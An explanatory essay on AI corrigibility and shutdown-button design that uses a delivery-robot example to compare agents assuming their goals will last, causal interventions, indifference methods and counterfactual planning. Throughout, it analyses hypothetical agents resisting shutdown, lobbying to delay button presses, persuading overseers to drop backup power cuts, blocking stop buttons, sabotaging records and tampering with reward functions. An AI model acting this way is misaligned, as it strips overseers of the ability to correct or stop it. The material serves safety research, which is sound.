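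O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, distinguish naive people, who believe their future preferences will be the same as their present ones, from sophisticated people, who know exactly what their future preferences will be. In February, almost anyone would rather do seven hours of an unpleasant job on 1 April than eight hours on 15 April, but when 1 April comes, most people put it off. In the model, a person multiplies all later burdens and rewards by a number β below 1. If β is 0.8, the later job feels like 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 hours on 1 April, which is less than the seven hours due that day. In February, both jobs lie in the future, so β shrinks them by the same proportion and the person prefers the shorter one. A naive person expects to do the job on 1 April, so only a sophisticated person would want to arrange a penalty for delay.

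An agent that assumes its goal will last is naive in this sense, although its preferences change because someone changes them.

### A contract that each side thinks it has won

*Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents* (Eliaz and Spiegler, 2006) works out what a firm would offer customers who differ in how well they foresee changes in their own tastes. The firm is certain that a customer's tastes will change, while the customer gives a probability θ to their staying the same. θ is 1 for a fully naive customer and 0 for a fully sophisticated one.

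In one example, a casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. After that game, they would pay up to $5 each for ten more. The casino offers games at $6 each, or a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99 in total. A naive visitor takes the promotion, expecting to play only the free game, but ends up playing all eleven. A sophisticated visitor pays $6 a game, because at that price they will stop after one.

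The naive visitor and the casino both expect to gain from the promotion, and each thinks the other is mistaken. Eliaz and Spiegler show that if the firm and the customer agreed on θ, the firm would offer everyone the same contract and exploit nobody.

Eliaz and Spiegler assume that the customer doesn't take a generous offer as a warning, either because the customer doesn't know that the firm is better informed or thinks the firm's knowledge applies only to other people.

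In their model, customers who are only slightly naive choose the safe contract. *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, which adapts the model to loans, finds instead that a borrower who mispredicts their own inconsistency "by even a little bit" chooses a contract under which they later delay repayment and pay a penalty. So making an agent's beliefs about its future nearly accurate may not protect it from every bad bargain.

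### Selling a concession too cheaply

Suppose an overseer offers the delivery robot 1 unit of value now in return for a concession, such as giving up its best route to another team. The concession would cost the robot's present goal 20 units, but it is due only if the overseers change that goal. With the accurate probability of a change, 0.532, the offer is worth

1 − 0.532 × 20 = −9.64

A robot that is certain its goal will last values the offer at 1 and accepts it. A robot that is 99% certain values it at 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.8 and also accepts. The robot would refuse only if it thought the chance of a change was above 5%.

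A robot with adjusted payoffs also accepts the offer, just as it would bet at any odds that its shutdown button won't be pressed. But it still assigns a 53.2% chance to a change in its goals, so it can understand why the overseer made the offer. A robot that literally believes its goals won't change thinks the overseer has paid for something that will never be delivered, and wrongly concludes that the overseer has made a mistake.

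That conclusion can damage later cooperation. Suppose the robot starts out 90% sure that this overseer is competent. It thinks that, when no change is coming, a competent overseer would make such an offer 5% of the time and a careless one 50% of the time. After the offer, its probability that the overseer is careless rises from 10% to

0.1 × 0.5 / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

The next time this overseer warns the robot about a closed bridge, it will give the warning less weight. Yet the overseer made the offer with care, expecting a change for good reason.

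A robot that is 99% sure its goals will not change could instead treat the offer as evidence of a change. If overseers who are planning a change make such offers half the time, Bayes' rule raises the robot's probability of a change from 1% to about 5.05%, which is just enough to make it refuse.

The overseer may misread the robot as well. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) simulated a naive agent that sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest path, passes a donut shop and gives in to temptation. Over three trips, an agent went to the donut shop twice and the café once. A program that allowed for naivety gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café, but one that didn't allow for it inferred a preference for donuts. Similarly, an overseer who thinks the robot shares the 53.2% forecast will infer from the robot's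 acceptance that it loses less than 1 / 0.532, or about 1.9 units, from the concession, when it actually loses 20.

In Eliaz and Spiegler's model, the firm can observe what the customer does but not the customer's tastes, which limits how much the two sides can bet. If both could verify a change of taste, they would want to bet without limit. Overseers can usually verify a change of goal because they have a record of the retraining. The robot might therefore promise everything it controls for a small payment. It might also dispute the debt if, after the retraining, it still assumed that its goals do not change and refused to believe the record.

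Outsiders could use the robot's belief that its goals will not change against the overseers. A van-hire firm might offer the robot a free week's hire in exchange for a large cancellation fee, payable if anyone retrains it. The robot would sign because it expects the fee will never be owed, and the robot's company would have to pay the fee if it retrained the robot.

### Evidence from gym members

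DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. Two of the clubs sold ten visits for $100, but most members chose a monthly fee. Members who paid over $70 a month without an employer subsidy went so rarely in their first six months that each visit cost $17.27 on average. Eighty per cent of them would have saved money by paying per visit. Over a whole membership, the average loss was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

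Health club members seem to have expected to go more often than they did. In a separate survey at a shopping mall, health club users forecast 9.5 visits for the following month, while members in the main study averaged 4.17. This comparison is only suggestive, because the survey covered just 48 people and they weren't the members whose visits the clubs recorded. DellaVigna and Malmendier favour the explanation that people are overconfident, either about their self-control or about how efficiently they will manage unpleasant tasks, but acknowledge that pressure from sales staff could account for most of the findings.

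The comparison between gym members and an AI agent fails in several ways. Overseers decide whether to change an agent's goal, whereas a gym doesn't decide how much its members will enjoy exercise next month. An overseer who has given the robot something in return for a concession can therefore bring that concession into effect by ordering the retraining. Eliaz and Spiegler mention a closer case, in which a firm offers a free trial that gets the customer hooked. Gym members also have months of missed visits to learn from, while the robot may have no experience of a goal change until it happens. Finally, a member who wastes $614 still wants the money, but the retrained robot may not care about a concession that hurts only its old goal. The loss then falls on whoever still values what that goal was for.

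The data on gym memberships suggest a precaution: overseers could require every agreement a robot makes to lapse unless someone renews it. Monthly memberships renewed automatically, and an average of 2.31 full months passed between a member's last visit and the end of the contract, which cost the member $187. Annual memberships ended unless the member renewed, and people who started with one lost nothing on average compared with paying per visit. A robot that expects to be around to cancel its agreements has no reason to avoid ones that renew automatically. If it is then retrained, it might go on paying for vans it no longer uses.

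### Handing over work and keeping records

Suppose retraining will erase the robot's memory of its routes, including which gates are locked and which customers are out in the mornings. Writing this down costs the robot 1 unit of delivery time. If its goal lasts, the notes are useless to it, because it remembers everything in them. If its goal changes, they will help the retrained robot make extra deliveries worth 4 to the present goal. The accurate value of writing them is

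0.532 × 4 − 1 ≈ 1.1

so a robot that foresaw the change would write them. A robot that is certain its goal will last values the notes at −1 and doesn't bother. Any records it does keep are for its own use. An entry such as "gate as before" is enough for a reader who remembers last time, but not for the engineer who has to take over the route.

An accurate forecast helps only when the old and new goals overlap. If the retrained robot would use the notes to cut deliveries, setting the present goal back by 4 units, a robot that foresaw this would give up as much as 2.1 units to destroy the notes. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes a more drastic version. A very capable AI that knew its preferences would shift might reduce its future self's intelligence or corrupt its information, so that the future self would defer to its past self's wishes. A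 robot that expects no change has no motive to sabotage its records or its future self, though its records may still be poor.

Overseers can still get good notes by rewarding the robot for them as part of its ordinary work. If the robot's present goal gives 2 units for notes that a stranger can follow, the robot gains a net 1 unit by writing them, even if it is certain that no one will ever need them. For a robot with the correction term f(a₁), the designer has to put this reward in the utility function for normal work, because the term cancels anything added to the shutdown utility.

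### Warning about the effects of a revision

The overseers plan to revise the robot's goal so that it cares about keeping parcels dry. The robot knows that one of its customers is a clinic that needs medicine every day, and that a robot with the new goal would stay in when it rains. A good colleague would warn the overseers that the clinic would miss deliveries on rainy days. But a robot that is certain the revision won't take effect expects the clinic to get its medicine as usual, so it sees no reason to warn them.

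Overseers could ask the robot directly what would happen to the clinic if they changed the robot's goal. A robot that is 99% sure its goal will last can answer, because its world model still contains cases where the goal changes, and its predictions within those cases may be accurate. A robot that assigns zero probability to a change has no such cases, so it would need another way to reason about the question, such as treating the change as an intervention.

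When the robot can answer, overseers have less reason to suspect it of lobbying if it thinks its goal is safe. It doesn't need to protect the goal by exaggerating the danger to the clinic, as a robot that expected to lose its goal could. It would gain from exaggerating only if it also wanted to avoid the inconvenience of a failed attempt to change the goal.

### Forecasts that overseers rely on

The robot delivers 50 parcels a day, and after retraining it would wrap each one and deliver 30. Its overseers ask for next week's daily average so that they can book warehouse staff. If the retraining would happen before the week begins, the accurate expectation is

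0.468 × 50 + 0.532 × 30 ≈ 39

A robot that is certain its goal will last answers 50, and one that is 99% sure answers 49.8. Overseers can easily correct the first robot's error if they know it assumes its goal will last. They can treat 50 as the forecast for a week without retraining and make their own forecast for a week with retraining.

A forecast is harder to correct when it doesn't appear to depend on the robot's goal. Suppose the overseers ask how likely a full review is to find a fault in the robot's work, and will pay for the review only if the answer is above one half. The accurate probability is 0.6, but a robot that has conditioned on its goal staying the same answers 0.186, so the overseers cancel the review. The parcels stay wet and the robot's goal doesn't change. The robot's false belief has therefore helped to make itself true, although the robot wasn't trying to protect its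 goal. The overseers may then trust its forecasts more, because its goal stayed the same as it predicted.

Overseers can avoid being misled by the agent's forecasts by not using them to decide whether to correct it, or by getting a second forecast from a source that doesn't assume the agent's goals will stay the same.

### What overseers gain from the mistake

An agent that expects its goals to stay the same also has no reason to bargain over changes to them. A robot with an accurate forecast would demand at least 10.64 units for the concession that the naive robot makes for 1. It could refuse to hand over its notes unless the engineers kept parcel counts in its new goal.

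An agent that believes its goals will not change may also take better care of things that its overseers will need later. O'Donoghue and Rabin show that naivety can help people resist an immediate reward. A naive person overestimates the benefit of waiting, and so holds out longer than a sophisticated person, who knows that they will give in eventually and sees less point in waiting.

Suppose the robot can deliver 3 extra parcels today by running its batteries flat, but the damage to them will mean 5 fewer deliveries next week. If the overseers change its goal, it will sort parcels in the warehouse instead, so the damage won't reduce its deliveries. A robot that correctly estimates a 0.468 chance of keeping its goal values running the batteries flat at 3 − 0.468 × 5 ≈ 0.7 deliveries and does it. A robot that is certain its goal will last values it at 3 − 5 = −2 and spares the batteries, which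 the overseers will also need if they move the robot to the warehouse.

However, the assumption doesn't remove every motive for obstruction. Retraining takes the robot off the road for a morning, whether or not it succeeds. A robot that sees the engineers coming and is certain they will fail expects to lose perhaps 3 deliveries for nothing. If it could avoid them by parking somewhere else and losing only 1 delivery, it would come out 2 ahead. It has much less at stake than a robot that expects to lose its goal, and crediting it with 3 deliveries for the lost morning would be enough to keep it at the dock.

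## Cutting the assumption off from its causes

Many of the delivery robot's false predictions about its overseers arise because it treats the assumption that its goal will last as evidence, and so revises its beliefs about everything that could have changed the goal. A designer can prevent this by imposing the assumption as an intervention, which fixes one variable without changing the probabilities of its causes. The robot then judges its overseers' opinions and intentions correctly, but expects all their attempts at correction to fail.

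### Setting a variable by hand

A causal model has a rule for each variable that determines its value from its direct causes and chance. Conditioning keeps all the rules and discards the cases that don't fit the new information. The intervention do(X = x), as Carey and Everitt define it, replaces the rule for X with the constant x and leaves every other rule unchanged, so it can change the model's predictions about the effects of X but not about its causes. For example, learning of a traffic jam makes it more likely that there has been an accident. If the police create the jam by closing two lanes, an accident is no more likely than before, but people are still late for work.

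In the robot's case, a fault leads to an attempt and an attempt leads to a change of goal. The intervention do(no change) deletes the rule that 95% of attempts change the goal and replaces it with a rule that the goal never changes. The rules for faults and attempts survive, so

P(fault found | do(no change)) = 0.6

P(attempt | do(no change)) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.56

Both figures are accurate, whereas conditioning gave 0.186 and 0.060. The robot also interprets news about its overseers correctly. If it reads that they have found a fault, it assigns a probability of 0.9 to an attempt.

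This also corrects some of the agent's decisions. It no longer asks for a second van in the mistaken hope that its overseers have found no fault. When they ask whether a full review would find a fault, it gives a probability of 0.6, and they go ahead with the review.

However, the robot still thinks attempts are likely, and it now predicts that every one will fail. It expects a failed attempt in 56% of futures, when the true figure is 2.8%. It will therefore be wrong about anything that depends on a failure, such as whether the engineers stay late to try again, order new equipment or cut the power.

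### Fixing the button instead of learning about it

Researchers turned to intervention to stop agents from managing the news, as the agent does when it builds an arm to press its shutdown button after tails. Olah and Taylor's full proposal, which Arbital describes, keeps their search for an action that makes its own assumed probability of a press true, but evaluates each case with an intervention:

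value of a = P(no press) × E[U_N | do(no press); a] + P(press) × E[U_S | do(press); a]

Under do(no press), the button stays up however the coin lands, so the agent with the arm can no longer treat an unpressed button as evidence of heads. Normal work is worth 5 with or without the arm. The agent facing the asteroid has no reason to seize its button either, because the asteroid's chance of hitting remains 99% under both interventions. If it leaves the button alone, a 10% chance of a press stays at 10%, and the search for a consistent probability no longer cycles.

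Carey and Everitt study a simpler version, which they credit to Taylor and call causal indifference. It gives the two cases equal weight and chooses the policy that maximizes

E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)]

This also fixes the failure with the construction machines. The quick software is now worth 100 − 1,000 = −900 and the careful software 99 + 0 = 99, so the agent writes the careful software, which stops when someone presses the button. No correction term cancels the penalty, because the agent plans both for the case where the button is pressed and for the case where it isn't.

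Carey and Everitt prove that causal indifference leads to obedience under weaker assumptions than utility indifference needs. Causal indifference requires that some obedient policy exist, but not that the best action for normal work preserve the ability to shut down. They define obedience using an intervention, so the agent must shut down under do(shutdown request) even if nobody would ever make that request in practice. Utility indifference secures obedience only to requests that have some chance of occurring.

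The proof also assumes that the overseers are vigilant, meaning they request a shutdown whenever stopping the agent would be better than letting it continue, given the information they have. Causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform them. If the delivery robot knows about wet parcels that its overseers haven't seen, telling them can't affect a decision that the intervention has already fixed.

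The intervention also makes the agent ignore obvious signs of what is about to happen. *stop buttons and causal graphs*, a LessWrong post that arrived at the same scheme independently, notes that the agent would ignore a hand moving towards its stop button and switch off only once it saw the button pressed. The agent would make no serious effort to press the button itself, but it wouldn't avoid standing on it if someone left it on the floor.

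### An event that the agent can't rig

A designer may want the effect of an intervention without rewriting the agent's causal model. Armstrong and O'Rourke get it by changing the reward. Their causal counterfactual starts with an event X that the agent could influence, such as an order to change its goal. The agent should pursue a reward R₁ if X happens and R₀ if it doesn't, without trying to affect which of them it gets. The designer finds two further events, Y₁ and Y₀, that the agent can't influence, and pays it

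R = R₀ if Y₀ happens, R₁ if Y₁ happens, and 0 otherwise

The events have to meet these conditions after any history h:

- Y₁ is no more probable than X would be if the agent did everything it could to prevent X. Likewise, Y₀ is no more probable than "not X" would be if the agent did everything it could to bring X about.
- Y₁ is statistically independent of R₁, and Y₀ of R₀.
- Y₁ and Y₀ never both have a probability of zero.

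Suppose that X is certain, whatever the agent does. Then Y₀ has zero probability by the first condition, and Y₁ has nonzero probability by the last. Since Y₁ is independent of R₁, the agent's expected reward is P(Y₁) × E[R₁], so it does best by maximizing R₁. If "not X" is certain, it does best by maximizing R₀, for the same reason. The overseers' actual decision therefore determines which reward the agent maximizes, even though the agent is rewarded only when events outside its influence occur.

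At the concert venue, Y₀ is the event that a human checks someone's ID and finds it valid, and Y₁ is the event that a human checks and finds no valid ID. The robot gains 1 for serving a drink if Y₀ occurs and loses 1 if Y₁ occurs. Because the checks also correct wrong wristbands, the robot can't gain more from drinks by handing out extra wristbands, and it again serves only people it believes are old enough.

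Armstrong and O'Rourke contrast this with a policy counterfactual, which rewards the agent according to what would have happened if it had followed a default policy, such as asking everyone for ID. That works when a suitable default exists, but it means that people's actual decisions don't affect the agent's reward.

For a shutdown button, a hidden die could supply the two events. With a very small probability ε, the die activates a mechanism that silently holds the button up. With the same probability, it activates one that silently presses the button. Otherwise it does nothing and the button works normally. The agent can see the button but not the die, and its utility counts only the cases in which one of the mechanisms is active: U_N, with weight q, if the mechanism holds the button up, and U_S, with weight 1 − q, if it presses it. In those cases pushing the button or guarding it makes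 no difference, so the agent does neither. The objective amounts to

ε × (q × E[U_N | do(no press)] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | do(press)])

When q is one half, the agent serves the average of its two goals until it sees the button's state. It also collects resources and puts off important decisions until then, because the button will show which goal counts. When q is close to 1, the agent plans almost entirely for the case where it keeps its present goal.

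### What the agent expects when the button fails

Arbital reports a suspicion that agents of this kind would misbehave because they assign a probability at or near zero to the actual world, where people who want to press a button push it and it goes down. The agent cares only about cases in which the button's position does not depend on whether anyone pushes it, and its decisions reflect this strange relationship between the button and human intentions.

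One result is that it makes bad bets. Suppose someone offers the delivery robot a ticket that costs 1 and pays 5 if the overseers attempt to change its goal and fail. A robot that plans with do(no change) values the ticket at

0.56 × 5 − 1 = 1.8

and buys it. At the true probability the ticket is worth 0.028 × 5 − 1 = −0.86. The robot that had conditioned on its goal staying the same would refuse, because it gives a failed attempt a probability of only 0.060. So the intervention, which corrected the robot's beliefs about its overseers' motives, has opened it to a bet that the cruder method would have turned down. Any trader with ordinary beliefs about buttons could profit from this.

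A more dangerous result is that the agent has a reason to resist its overseers' other methods of control. When people press a shutdown button and nothing happens, they don't go home. They pull the plug, or in the extreme case use explosives. Suppose that after a failed attempt the robot's overseers would cut its power 80% of the time, which would cost it 10 deliveries. For the price of 1 delivery, the robot can prevent this by persuading them beforehand that failed updates are harmless. With do(no change), the persuasion is worth

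0.56 × 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 3.48

deliveries, so the robot manipulates them. At the true frequency of failed attempts it would be worth −0.78, and the robot that had conditioned would also leave them alone. With the intervention, the robot no longer cares whether the first attempt goes ahead, but it works to disable the back-up.

In principle, the overseers could promise not to use other means if the button failed. But the robot would have to believe them, and keeping the promise would leave them helpless if the button really did break.

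Both results depend on the agent weighing the futures by the wrong probabilities. The agent may know that its overseers' buttons nearly always work, but it disregards almost all the probability in its own world model. In the small part that remains, every time someone presses a button, it fails.

### Relying on a rare physical event

The die scheme uses a random event in place of an intervention. *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (Armstrong, 2015) recommends this as a general way to build counterfactuals. The designer picks a random event that the AI can't manipulate, such as the outcome of a chaotic process or a past result that was recorded but not revealed. Pressing the button changes the AI's goal only if the event has its almost certain outcome, and the AI plans for the unlikely case in which it doesn't.

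The comments on *Double indifference is better indifference* show why a random event helps. In their example, an agent builds a subagent and then goes to sleep. The subagent will receive between 1 and 10 units of material, each amount equally likely, and can turn each unit into a paperclip. It can also press a button that switches the original agent's goal from paperclips to staples, and it can make 42 staples. If it never presses the button, it makes 5.5 paperclips on average.

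Suppose the agent programs it to press the button whenever it receives 5 units or fewer. The unpressed cases then average 8 paperclips. If a correction term compensates the agent by that average, the pressed cases are also worth 8, and the agent seems to gain 2.5 paperclips by tying the button to bad luck. Now suppose each press has a tiny chance of failing at random, and the compensation equals what the agent would expect after a failed press. Failed presses still occur only in cases with 5 units or fewer, so they average 3 paperclips. The plan is then worth 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 5.5, and the gain disappears.

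In symbols, if F is the random failure, the agent ends up maximizing approximately

E[u | F] = E[u | do(F)]

Conditioning and intervention coincide here because F has no causes in the model, so there is nothing upstream for conditioning to revise.

Armstrong used the same idea to make an AI act on a falsehood about a physical "miracle", such as thermal noise that happens to overwrite a signal in a wire. If X is the miracle, C a constant and u the utility that the AI is meant to pursue, its expected utility is

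P(not X) × C + P(X) × E[u | X]

This is effective disbelief, except that the cases the AI disregards contain almost all of the probability rather than a small part of it. The AI acts as if the miracle were certain, though its world model may give the miracle a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

The false assumption is supposed to stay local because the causes of noise in a wire have no bearing on the robot's other beliefs. If the robot's retraining command comes through a noisy wire, the robot can plan as if noise will garble the command without assuming that its overseers are satisfied, forgetful or incompetent. If the command arrives intact anyway, the robot considers only the cases in which noise replaced it with an identical command. The robot reads the command correctly, but acts as if the wording were accidental and therefore no evidence of what its overseers sent.

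Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Armstrong's post that conditioning on a very improbable event favours strange hypotheses. To take an invented case, suppose noise garbles one command in a trillion. The robot also gives a probability of one in a billion to being inside a test whose designers block half of all commands. A blocked command is then 500 times more likely to mean a test than noise:

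(10⁻⁹ × 0.5) / 10⁻¹² = 500

A robot that planned for a blocked command would plan as if it were in the test and its parcels weren't real. If noise blocked one command in a thousand, the odds would favour noise by about two million to one. Christiano concludes that the event can't safely be too rare. A designer could instead give the AI a world model confident enough to rule out strange hypotheses, but he expects that to cause other odd behaviour.

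He was more worried about how people react when a button that almost always works fails, since they will probably panic and turn the machine off some other way. The false assumption is only about the wire, but it affects the overseers as soon as they notice that their command has failed.

Christiano sees less of a problem with events that are reasonably likely. Suppose that each Monday a lottery with a 10% chance of "no" decides whether the engineers may retrain the robot that week. A "no" comes up every few months, so it alarms nobody, and the robot can plan for a week on the assumption of a "no" without expecting anything odd. However, one correction in ten has to wait. The remedy also works less well if the robot plans further ahead. The chance of ten refusals in a row is one in ten billion, and the overseers would suspect a rigged lottery long before the tenth. A robot that assumed it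 would keep its goal for ten weeks would again be planning for alarmed overseers.

A false assumption can also cause harm through what the agent builds. In *high impact from low impact*, two AIs that avoid having large effects each supply one coordinate for a laser aimed at an asteroid. Each acts as if the other's coordinate will be wrong, so it expects the laser to miss and sees no harm in giving its own coordinate correctly, and the laser hits. But either AI could also build a subagent that behaves well if the other coordinate is wrong and wildly if it is right. The AI would not object to this, because it plans only for the case in which the subagent behaves well.

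### Moving the intervention back to what people want

If the agent goes wrong because it expects attempts to fail, a designer could intervene earlier, on whether anyone wants to make an attempt. A proposal from 2021, *Stop button*, does this. Let B be 1 if someone presses the button and the AI stops promptly, and 0 if not, and let V be the AI's original utility. The AI maximizes

U = B_s + V_f

where B_s is the value B would have if a human tried to press the button, and V_f is the value V would have if no human did. To compute these, the AI simulates the world twice and resets the people's wishes in each simulation, whatever the rest of the model predicts about them.

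An AI with this utility has an incentive to keep the button working, because a broken one lowers B_s. It doesn't press the button without being asked, since that would lower V_f. It also gains nothing by manipulating people, because the simulations determine their wishes regardless of what it does.

*Stop button* also lists several flaws. The AI might watch people obsessively for signs that they want it to stop, so that it could press the button for them more reliably than they could themselves. It has no incentive to connect its other projects to the button. In one of the proposal's scenarios, the AI stops on request while its drones kill everyone, and this still scores high on both terms. The threat of being stopped also doesn't make the AI behave better, because it doesn't reason that people will try to press the button if it does something they hate.

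A commenter asked how the AI could both ignore and respect the wishes it causes. Suppose its prospects under V have fallen, so being stopped looks attractive. It could frighten people into pressing the button, but it refrains because wishes it has caused don't count. Later, it starts on a plan that would kill everyone, and people want to stop it. The plan caused that wish, so by the same rule the AI could ignore it, lock the doors and shield the button.

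The proposer replied that the AI has no special way to tell an imposed wish from an ordinary one. It learns its policy in simulations where people sometimes want to stop it whatever it has done, and a policy of locking the doors scores badly there. The commenter answered that a capable AI would notice after training that people's wishes now plainly depended on its behaviour, which they never had in training, so its good behaviour in training would guarantee little. It might even test people by alarming them and watching whether they reached for the button. The proposer admitted underestimating this problem, but thought it mattered less for a stop button, because the AI shuts down soon after anyone tries to stop it.

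The two agreed that an AI sees no benefit in hiding its purposes from people if it assumes its actions don't affect whether they want to stop it. But the assumption is false, and others can exploit it. Someone could bet the AI $100,000 that it will be shut down if it does something very unsafe. The AI would accept, because it thinks the unsafe act doesn't make a shutdown more likely. A follow-up, *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility*, suggests rewarding an AI for a causal connection between what people want and what happens, instead of for the outcomes themselves.

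For the delivery robot, fixing the overseers' wishes has much the same effect as do(no attempt). The table compares this with fixing the change of goal.

| The robot's probability of | Accurate model | do(no change) | do(no attempt) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fault found | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| an attempt | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0 |
| a fault found but no attempt | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| an attempt that fails | 0.028 | 0.56 | 0 |

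Under either intervention, the robot still predicts accurately how its overseers judge its work, which it did not do under conditioning. With do(no attempt), it expects no failed attempts, so it has no reason to talk its overseers out of cutting the power, and it refuses the ticket that pays out if an attempt fails. But it expects them to find a fault and do nothing about it ten times as often as they really would. It would pay 1 for a ticket that returns 3 if they let a fault pass, expecting to gain 0.8 on average when it would really lose 0.82. It would also leave parcels in the rain while its overseers watch, because it expects them to complain but not act.

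An intervention has to break the causal chain somewhere, and the agent will be wrong about the link that it breaks. Expecting people to tolerate faults seems safer than expecting their corrections to fail. An agent that expects tolerance behaves badly openly and has no motive to interfere with its own correction, whereas one that expects corrections to fail has a motive to disable whatever its overseers would try next.

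## Keeping an accurate world model and planning with a separate one

A designer can keep the goal-stability assumption out of the model that an agent learns from experience. The agent keeps that model as accurate as it can and chooses its actions with a separate planning model or rule that includes the assumption. To test whether this separation limits the assumption's effects, the designer can check whether the agent predicts its overseers' behavior correctly when they ask, whether its plans use that prediction, and whether the separation survives when the agent learns, builds successors or modifies itself.

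### Considering or ignoring a new reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study learning agents whose reward function is a program that the agent or its user can alter. An ordinary learner maximizes the reward it will receive, so it may rewrite the program to pay out more. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007, which is to have the agent score every future with the reward function it has now. Write Sₜ for the state of the world at time t and Θₜ for the reward function in force then. An agent deciding at time k maximizes

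Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

so it no longer gains by installing a more generous function.

If the reward function changes, the agent's later actions will serve the new one and may undo its earlier work. For example, it might push rocks into a goal area, then clear them out to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency. An agent can either allow for it when planning or ignore it.

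They compare the two with causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Suppose an agent acts twice. If it considers time-inconsistency, its diagram contains the path

first action → Θ₂ → second action → S₃ → reward, as scored by Θ₁

The agent's first action can affect its next reward function, Θ₂, which determines the second action and so the final state. The agent scores that state by its current reward function, Θ₁, so it does best by keeping Θ₂ the same as Θ₁. This diagram represents Omohundro's argument for goal preservation. If an agent ignores time-inconsistency, it plans as if Θ₁ will also determine its second action. Its diagram has no path from Θ₂ to the reward, so the agent has no reason to protect or change Θ₂.

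*Rocks and diamonds* is a small grid world that shows how agents that consider time-inconsistency differ from those that ignore it. The agent pushes objects into a goal area, and one number sets its reward for each rock while another sets its reward for each diamond. The user wants diamonds, but the agent starts with a function that rewards rocks. If the agent crosses the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also switch either number between −1 and +1 by stepping on a marked square. An ordinary learner does best by setting both numbers to +1 and collecting everything. An agent that considers time-inconsistency avoids both the user and the marked squares, and gathers rocks. An agent that ignores it doesn't use the marked squares either, but it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

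The proof for the ignoring agent requires that its reward function affect the world only through the agent's actions, and that the function score states of the world but not future reward functions. These conditions can fail. For example, if people can read the agent's reward function, the agent may have an incentive to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

The ignoring agent plans as if its later actions will serve its current goal, which is false whenever the user changes its reward function. This assumption is part of its planning rule, so the agent doesn't need to predict future reward functions. Everitt and colleagues note that this makes the algorithm simpler, but that it may be harder to train an agent on a hypothetical objective. The ignoring agent also won't protect its reward function from accidents. They conclude that whether to use this agent depends on whether it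 matters more to protect the reward function or to let the user change it.

Agents that try to learn the intended reward function can instead plan for several possible updates, which may make them more careful about side effects, but they may dismiss a real update as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, so that the agent plans for what it may learn but ignores possible changes to the learning process itself. If the learning went wrong, the user could then replace that process without the agent resisting.

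### A factory with a perfect forecast

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that predicts the future without error but still plans badly for a change it knows is coming. The agent runs a car factory and earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After six steps, people decide that the factory should stop making petrol cars, so they press a button that makes the agent lose 2 for each petrol car it builds from then on. In any step, the agent can build ten cars of either kind, or build nine petrol cars and use its spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press.

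Without a safeguard, the agent lobbies for delay. Holtman removed this incentive by setting the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press. He therefore has the agent calculate the balancing reward itself when people press the button. This reward compensates the agent for the change, much as in Armstrong and O'Rourke's seamless transition. At all five levels of lobbying power shown, the corrected agent built petrol cars for six steps, then switched to electric ones, and never lobbied.

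Holtman warns that it isn't quite accurate to say this agent believes no one will press the button. Its calculations include the exact time of the press, but that time doesn't affect its investments. In one test, the agent gave up production in the sixth step, just before the press, to build a line that makes 20 petrol cars per step, and then never used the line. In another, it wouldn't spend a step on an improvement that would have raised its electric output after the press from 10 cars to 20. Before the press, 20 electric cars earn no more than 10 petrol ones, so the improvement looked worthless. The agent did build the improvement when it raised output to 25 electric cars.

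The agent also fails to protect equipment it will need later. In a third test, a process was going to disable electric production at step 10, and stopping it in advance would have meant giving up one car. The agent did not stop it, so it made electric cars for three steps after the press and then made nothing.

Holtman fixes this by adding a penalty of 10,000 to the agent's normal rewards in any situation from which an agent with the new rewards could not earn a set minimum. The agent then gives up the one car to protect electric production. Since the penalty doesn't depend on when people press the button, it gives the agent no reason to lobby. The design makes the agent prepare for a press without letting it use its forecast of one.

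Letting the forecast back into the agent's planning is riskier. When Holtman reduced the correction to 90% of its full value, the agent took some account of what would happen after the button press. This led it to give a new petrol line a working stop function, which the fully corrected agent had no preference about, but it also led the agent to lobby for a later press.

### A planning world without a stop button

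*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) explicitly separates the two models. An agent records what it observes in the real world, which Holtman calls the learning world, and a learning system uses this record to produce a function L that predicts how the environment responds to actions. At each step, the agent builds a planning world from L, its present situation and its reward function. It finds the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real world. A "counterfactual planner" is an agent whose planning world deliberately differs from the real one.

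His main example has a stop button, a time limit and a limit on the agent's expected reward. If people press the button, or the agent passes either limit, its program switches to a stop mode and issues no more commands. The planning world has no stop mode. People there still press the button when L predicts that they would, but the agent carries on working, so it gains nothing by preventing the press. This resembles the intervention do(no change), under which overseers attempt corrections that always fail, except that the false assumption is confined to the planning world.

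Holtman answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would see its stop button as an obstacle and remove it. The objection treats the planning-world agent and the real agent as one. Only the planning-world agent maximizes the reward function, and no stop button can interrupt it. The real agent just carries out the actions calculated to be best in the planning world.

But those actions can still include blocking the button for another reason. Holtman imagines an agent that wants paperclips and considers threatening people until they help make some. L predicts people's reactions, and people give in more easily when they can't reach a stop button. The agent may therefore block the button first, even though the button wouldn't stop it in the planning world. If overseers would always reach the button in time, the plan would fail in the planning world too, and the incentive would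 disappear. The ceiling on expected reward might also stop the agent if its plan looked very likely to succeed.

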